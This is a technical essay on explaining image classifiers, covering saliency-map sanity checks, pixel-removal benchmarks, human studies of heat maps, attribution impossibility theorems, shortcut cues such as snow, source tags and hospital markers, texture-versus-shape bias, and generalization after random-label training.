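A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1. They randomized the weights block by block, from the logits down to the first layer, and redrew the maps at each stage.

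Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. This is because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the photograph itself when the baseline is black, so the outline appears in the map whatever the slopes are.

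In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The results were similar. An integrated-gradients map of a handwritten zero still showed the zero, so an analyst could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues traced this resemblance to convolution. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, the slope at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it have outputs that pass through the ReLU. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

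One of the methods that failed, Guided Grad-CAM, had earlier done well in a test with people. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from VGG and AlexNet for pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. With Guided Grad-CAM, the workers rated VGG, the more accurate network, as more reliable by 1.27 points on a scale that went up to 2. But the two networks differ in design as well as in training, so their maps could differ even if the trained weights had little influence.

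*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the original test depends on the images used. If a picture contains one object, maps from a trained and a random network may both outline it. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be informative on other images.

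### Removing the marked pixels

Another kind of test removes pixels in order of their scores and plots the label's probability as it falls. The area under this curve is small if the probability falls quickly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM on 200 pictures of hands, compared with 0.211 when pixels were removed in random order. The maps also passed the randomisation test, because they became almost uniform when the last layers were given random weights.

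Removing pixels produces pictures unlike any the network has seen, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the network after each removal. They replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. They did this for ImageNet and for collections of bird and food photographs.

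When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the fall without retraining had therefore come from the pictures being unlike those the network was trained on. In retrained networks, removing the pixels that gradient maps, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the picture, was no better. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave maps that did far better than random selection, and Hooker's team could not fully explain why.

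They acknowledge that retraining has its own drawback, because the network being tested is no longer the one the map describes. Suppose the original network recognises fire engines by their ladders. Once the ladders are removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the red paint instead, and accuracy hardly falls even though the map correctly highlighted the ladders. A small fall is therefore only weak evidence against a map, although a large one is good evidence for it.

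The test also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method. Blurring the detailed maps removed the difference, although blurring adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry maps.

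Researchers have not settled on a better test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the results of removal tests without retraining depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted label or the correct one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, so the result depends less on any one of them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, so integrated gradients passes it automatically.

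Some researchers check instead whether a map marks the object that people have outlined. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports these scores separately from faithfulness, because a classifier may be using the surroundings. If a classifier relies on the snow behind a husky, a map that marks only the snow is correct even though it misses the dog.

### What people can do with a map

Besides the husky and wolf task and the fox task, Colin and colleagues ran one with leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. After screening, about 240 people remained in each task, roughly 30 for each kind of map. The table gives the percentage of labels that people predicted correctly in the last of three rounds.

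| Seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit on huskies and wolves, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave one on leaves. A coarse map is enough to tell a dog from its background, but presumably not to pick out the veins of a leaf. No method gave a significant benefit on foxes.

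These participants were trying to learn a rule, but people who use a classifier more often want to know whether a particular label is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps and other kinds of explanation help with that, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the network's label, but not the label's name, and judged whether the label was correct. They accepted 72 per cent of the correct labels and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. With ImageNet pictures, the figures were 71 and 55 per cent.

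In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25 per cent. They picked the right map 71 per cent of the time when the network had labelled the bird correctly, but only 26 per cent of the time when it had not. So the maps were almost no help when someone checking the network would need them most. Kim and colleagues chose birds and hid the names so that people could not rely on what they already knew. A bird expert who knew the label might learn more from a map.

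Some newer studies ask people what they think of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how much a map made them trust the classification. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name the object from the marked pixels alone and then chose the clearest of several maps. Since the participants in HIVE accepted most of the wrong labels, a high rating for trust or clarity is poor evidence that a map is accurate.

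### A theorem about adding up

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are well regarded partly because of their mathematical guarantees. People often use the scores from these methods to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of the guarantees do not help with such predictions.

One guarantee is the general form of completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the network's output for the image minus its average output over the baseline. The other is linearity, which applies when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature's score must then equal the score it would get from its own function alone.

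The theorem applies to any image, any pixel in it, and any two ways the logit might respond to small changes in that pixel, such as rising or falling as the pixel gets brighter. No rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method can tell the two responses apart better than guessing, if the rule has to work for every network under consideration. More exactly, the rates at which the rule correctly identifies each response, each taken at its worst over all these networks, add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves by being right half the time in each case.

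The theorem holds only if the pixel's value can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. The set of networks must also be varied enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. The set of large enough ReLU networks is varied enough.

A single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, is enough to show the idea of the proof. One function is f(x) = x. Another climbs from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the input to get the same score for both functions, f(1) − f(0) = 1, yet raising x slightly increases the first output and decreases the second. The same problem arises for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where integrated gradients gives a score of 1 although small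 changes to x don't affect the output. The gradient's score of 0, which looked like a mistake earlier, correctly describes the effect of small changes.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of three image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and compared the effects with the scores the methods gave. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. However, single pixels are a severe test, since few people want to know what one pixel does.

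They recommend running the network on changed images instead. Suppose someone wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, roughly 20,000 runs will detect a relevant effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. A good laptop takes 0.008 seconds per image, so it finishes in under three minutes.

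Later results suggest that overlapping information between features is another obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models may rely on different features. Its examples are tables of data, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions, while scoring them in groups can succeed.

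### Where the evidence is and what it is

Heat maps are easier to defend as answers to narrower questions. A gradient map describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, while integrated gradients divides up the difference between the picture's output and the baseline's, so the two maps can differ without either being wrong. It also matters which labels are being compared. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of fur texture, which may help explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose a dog over a cat. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits gives a map for such a comparison.

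Maps have also exposed real faults, such as a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag and a classifier of doctors and nurses that relied on faces and hairstyles. The map only has to suggest a fault, which people can then test by changing the pictures. Looking at many maps together reduces the risk of being misled by one odd picture. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined the scores for parts of Chihuahuas across many photographs and found that six methods largely agreed, although related methods can agree because they share the same error.

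Finding a copyright tag is an easy case for heat maps, because people can guess what the evidence is once they see where it is, but the foxes were harder. Colin and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the regions that the maps marked in each pair of classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped, since a map shows only where the evidence is.

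Occlusion also doesn't show which property of a region the network used. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the Pomeranian's face, they removed its colour, the texture of its fur, the outline of its muzzle and the arrangement of its eyes together, so the map would look the same whichever of these the network used. To tell them apart, researchers need pictures that change one property and keep the others, such as a dog's face with its outline intact and another animal's fur.

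## From 2016: texture, background and other cues that decide the label

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained the best-known example of a classifier that uses the wrong cue, and described it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Then they trained a linear classifier on the output of one of the first layers of Google's Inception network. That layer responds mostly to edges and colours, so the classifier had little chance of learning what a wolf looks like. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

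"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether people would notice that a classifier had been deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In the experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten pictures with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without any. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's heat maps, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment is good evidence that a heat map can make a planted fault easier to spot, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a fault.

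Ordinary training produces such faults. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a classifier that used the presence of people to tell Siberian huskies from the very similar Alaskan malamutes. On 60 pictures, the average score for "Siberian husky" was 0.377. Pasting a person into the lower right of each picture lowered it to 0.265, level with the malamute score. Pasting in a blank patch instead lowered it only to 0.342, so most of the fall came from the person and not from covering part of the picture.

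Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a classifier that recognised horses by a line of text. The classifier was of an older kind, built on Fisher vectors rather than a neural network, and its training images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs from Flickr. Its heat map for a horse picture marked the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL contest had overlooked the tags for many years.

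Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs, but this network had a different fault. Its input pictures had to be square, so a program filled in the borders, and around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this blue filling as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when the researchers filled the borders differently. They had missed the fault when they looked through the heat maps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

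### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

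A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each of its own hospitals separately, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. This makes sense if the network was partly recognising the hospital, which helps only when the test mixes hospitals. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by hospital alone reaches 0.861 on the mixed test.

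A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But covering the tokens would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent probability.

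To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5 per cent of its patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
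|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. They did not improve on images from Indiana. Whether they got worse there is less certain, because the Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

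The first COVID-19 classifiers had an even easier shortcut. Their makers usually took the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these classifiers, told the Allen School (2021) that such data lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets". In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), the team trained networks the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

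DeGrave and colleagues then replaced the left or right marker on X-rays with one typical of the positive images, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The opposite swap lowered them. Both swaps changed the odds more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently. Taking all the images from one region of Spain did not solve the problem.

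Collecting images more carefully may reduce such cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect a single kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Elephant skin on a cat

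Tags and tokens are cues that happen to occur in one collection of images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed more broadly that convolutional networks classify ordinary photographs mostly by texture. Many researchers had assumed that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested their proposal with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

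They made the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network responds to it in two prescribed ways. At each position, the responses should resemble those to the cat photograph, which preserves the layout. Over the picture as a whole, pairs of neurons should be active together as much as they are for the elephant skin:

G(k, l) = Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) × Aₗ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the response of neuron k at position (i, j). Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which patterns occur together but not where they are. Matching the G of an elephant image therefore reproduces the texture of the skin but not the shape of the elephant.

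The ingredients were 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and clock. For manufactured things, a texture was usually a crowd of them, such as many bottles side by side. The researchers used only ingredients that AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly. From the 7,680 possible pairs they made 1,280 pictures, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category, and left out the 80 without a conflict when they analysed the answers. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

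shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for InceptionV1, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG. People often named the shape even when the researchers told them to ignore it and name the texture. When the researchers instead filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture, the networks favoured texture less strongly, so part of the result depends on how the pictures are made.

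Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 that started from weights learned on normal photographs and was then trained only on these stylised images had a shape share of 81 per cent. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use shape, and the preference for texture must come largely from the training images. The retrained network still reached 82.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on normal test images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on both collections and then on normal images alone raised top-1 accuracy slightly, from the usual 76.1 per cent to 76.7.

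The idea that texture might be enough came partly from BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built by modifying ResNet-50. A BagNet computes logits for every small patch separately and averages them, so it cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. It works much like the visual words of the years before AlexNet, except that training chooses the features. Geirhos and colleagues report these top-5 accuracies for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image:

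| Network | Largest area it can use at once | Normal images | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

BagNet-33 did better than a single AlexNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 per cent of the image. This shows that small patches contain enough evidence to label most ImageNet photographs, although ResNet-50 may also use other evidence.

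### Removing one cue at a time

Making two cues conflict shows which one a network weights more, but measuring how well the network does without a cue requires removing it. Suppose a network adds 3 to the cat logit for a cat's outline and 4 for a cat's fur, does the same for an elephant's outline and skin, and gives no other label more than 2. It will label every cat with elephant skin an elephant, so its shape share is zero. But it will still label a normal cat picture correctly if someone smooths away the fur, which leaves the cat logit at 3, or breaks up the outline, which leaves it at 4.

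In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested networks by removing cues from pictures. They also criticised the conflict pictures. The textures in those pictures contain colours and pieces of outline, and they fill the background as well as the object, which gives them an advantage in a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

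Their test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. The 20 human participants chose from written category names. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

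| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The two tests also gave very different results for people, who nearly always chose shape over texture in the conflict test, although scrambling the overall shape barely reduced their accuracy.

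The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it appears in the table. By the researchers' own measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles. In a control with an 8 × 8 grid, drawing those edges onto an unshuffled picture lowered the score of the basic ResNet-50 to 0.54, and shuffling lowered it to 0.07. The false edges therefore explain some of the drop, but not all of it.

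The tiles of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2 per cent of the 33-pixel patches that BagNet-33 uses would fit inside a single tile. Shuffling the tiles would probably make a BagNet much less accurate too, even though the model ignores how its patches are arranged. So the result for ResNet-50 is compatible with a network that uses patterns a few dozen pixels across and makes little use of the whole outline. Geirhos and colleagues would probably call many of these patterns texture, while Burgert and colleagues call them local shape. The re-test does refute the stronger idea that ResNet-50 cannot classify images without fine surface detail, since the network kept four-fifths of its accuracy.

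Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original pictures. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their first choice matched the shape for 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture for 21 per cent. People often disagreed about which texture they were seeing. The shape share also does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right.

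Kim and colleagues made separate shape and texture pictures for 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right label among all the classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, almost even between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the original test. The researchers chose these classes to make both cues clear, so the new figure may not hold for a typical photograph.

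Larger models no longer show ResNet-50's strong bias towards texture on the original test. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on 142 million unlabelled images. All three DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model chose shape significantly more often than texture, while the other two OpenCLIP models did not differ significantly from an even split. On the new test, all six preferred shape.

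### Backgrounds

Classifiers can also use an image's background to label it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested this with ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. When the researchers removed the object and left only its surroundings, classifiers often still gave the right label. Backgrounds therefore contain useful evidence, but a classifier might not use them when the object is visible.

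To find out, the researchers cut objects out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set, the background came from another picture of the same class, and in the other it came from a picture of a random class. The measure of dependence is

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Comparing the second set with untouched photographs would have been misleading, because cutting and pasting leaves traces that can cause errors by themselves. Both sets contain these traces, so the gap between the sets excludes their effect. The researchers found that classifiers mislabeled objects because of the background, especially when it suggested a different class.

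Random backgrounds can mislead a classifier, while plain ones only give it less information. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a newer study of objects and their surroundings, therefore includes objects on plain black, plain white and random noise. The noise has a mix of coarse and fine variation similar to that of a natural photograph, so it helps check whether an empty background is itself confusing.

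### When a cue is a mistake

The horse and X-ray classifiers are examples of what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the right label in the available images but is not what people wanted it to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. He could not answer when he didn't see their faces.

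Training reinforces any cue that lowers the loss, so learning a shortcut is not a failure of gradient descent. Geirhos and colleagues ask why a network should learn much else if texture is sufficient. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more images do not necessarily help. New images from the same sources will contain the same cue.

A cue can work everywhere and still be useless, so trying a classifier on images from elsewhere won't reveal every mistake. That test does expose the horse classifier's mistake, because most images of horses have no tag. But doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung, by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of the condition show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at every hospital and miss the untreated patients in the emergency department,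 who most need the diagnosis. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too, so a classifier that uses sex to guess who has COVID-19 might pass a test there.

Other cues look like shortcuts but are reasonable to use. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, networks trained on satellite images depended heavily on texture, which is sensible because farmland has no characteristic outline. A birdwatcher deciding between two similar warblers can also use the surrounding reeds as good evidence. Whether relying on a cue is a mistake depends on where people will use the classifier and what they will do with the label, neither of which can be determined from the images alone.

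### From the cue to the computation

Suppose a ResNet-50 labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant". The network may have no neurons that respond to the outline of a cat, or it may have them but give them too little weight in the last layer to override the response to the skin. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the deeper layers contained information about shape, but that the networks did not consistently use it to choose the label. This makes the second explanation plausible. Retraining the last layer might be enough to repair the network in the second case, but not in the first.

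With stylised training, the shape share could have risen from 22 to 81 per cent because the network developed new outline neurons or because it gave more weight to old ones. The labels alone may not show which happened, because two networks that differed in this way could give the same label to all 1,280 conflict pictures. Researchers would have to examine the neurons and weights to tell the two networks apart.

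## From 2017: tracing a label back to the training images

Geirhos and colleagues made a ResNet-50 rely more on shape than on texture by changing only its training images. Part of the explanation for a classifier's label must therefore lie in the training images and the labels people gave them.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image a random label, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. Each image kept its random label throughout training. They used the same networks and training settings as for the correct labels.

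| Network and collection | Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Correct | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

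Test accuracy after training on random labels was necessarily no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the networks could fit the random labels, and doing so took only a little longer than fitting the correct ones. They also fitted pictures made of random pixels, and began to fit them sooner than mislabelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random-pixel pictures differ more from one another than, for example, two photographs of frogs do.

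They also proved that a much smaller network is enough for this. Take n images of d numbers each, and a network with one hidden layer that computes

c(x) = w₁ × ReLU(a·x − b₁) + … + wₙ × ReLU(a·x − bₙ)

Here a·x is a weighted sum of the image's numbers. If a is chosen so that every image gets a different sum, the images can be ordered from smallest sum to largest, with one threshold b just below each. The first image then activates only the first neuron, the second image activates the first two, and so on. This means w₁ can be set to give the first image any output, then w₂ can be set to give the second image any output without changing the first, and so on. The network needs 2n + d weights. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

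The two small Inception networks in the table had the same design, training procedure and low training error. One labelled 86 per cent of new images correctly, while the other did no better than chance. These shared features therefore cannot by themselves explain why the first did well.

Another candidate was regularisation, the measures engineers take against memorisation, such as dropout, random crops and a penalty on large weights. With all of them, Inception v3 labelled 77.8 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 59.8 per cent without any. But 59.8 per cent is far above guessing, and with dropout and the penalty switched on, the network still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels.

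### What theory has added since

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error when a learner chooses from a limited enough set of functions. It gives no useful guarantee for a set that can fit any labels. Counting only the functions that gradient descent can reach does not restore the guarantee. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if those functions were limited enough, the network could not have fitted the random labels.

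Many researchers now believe that training tends to find simple functions among all those that fit the training images. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution whose weights have the smallest norm, or overall size. They also showed that a small norm is not enough to explain accuracy, because on MNIST a preprocessing step cut such a model's test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent while the norm of its weights rose from 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole set of functions, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of one function. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of one function to accuracy on new images.

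Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have since proved a connection under an explicit assumption about the data. Suppose that a small network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, could produce the right outputs. Take a larger network of width W and depth D, and pick its weights at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs it gets wrong is at most about

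w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof works by comparing volumes. A large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways, so the settings that behave like the small network far outnumber those that fit the training examples by accident. This also suits the random-label experiment. The network that Zhang and colleagues constructed to fit random labels has one hidden neuron for every image, so w equals n, the bound exceeds 1 and it guarantees nothing. The theorem does not say why a small network should be able to label photographs, and nobody picks weights this way in practice.

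Theorists can also now guarantee much lower error rates for particular networks. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared images by the list of numbers the network computes just before the logits, and let the training images with the most similar lists vote on each image's label. They measured the vote's errors, its agreement with the network, and how much the network changed when a fifth of the training images was left out. From these measurements, they proved that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 has an error of at most 12.4 per cent. Its measured error was 4.3 per cent. A 2022 bound for convolutional networks was 58.2 per cent.

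The guarantee relies on testing networks with images held out of their training, so it confirms that the network places similar images together but doesn't explain how gradient descent builds this grouping, a question Göring and colleagues leave open. A second experiment suggests that the grouping matters. When they added a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart inside the network, training accuracy stayed near 100 per cent while test accuracy fell towards the level of guessing.

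*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) offers part of an answer. Real patterns push the weights the same way in batch after batch, so their effects add up, while the pushes from wrong labels vary and partly cancel. Some of the error from wrong labels also ends up where it has no effect on any test prediction. The theory's quantities depend on the path a training run took, so it explains a finished run better than it predicts a future one.

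Researchers disagree about how much of a puzzle remains. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that some statisticians have worked for decades with models that have arbitrarily many parameters and still do well on new data. By contrast, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many proposed measures of a network's quality change substantially after small changes to training that barely affect its accuracy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the future but write that present understanding "remains primitive". None of these results explains why a particular photograph got its label.

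### One label per picture

If networks can learn whatever labels they are given, it matters where ImageNet's labels came from. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the search query that found a picture also fixed its label. The workers who checked the pictures were told to ignore any other objects in them. They never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. A worker who saw one of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds under the name of another therefore had little reason to reject the label.

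Tsipras and colleagues had people look again at 10,000 of the test images, this time with several possible labels side by side. 2,156 of the images showed objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most people thought the main object did not match the ImageNet label.

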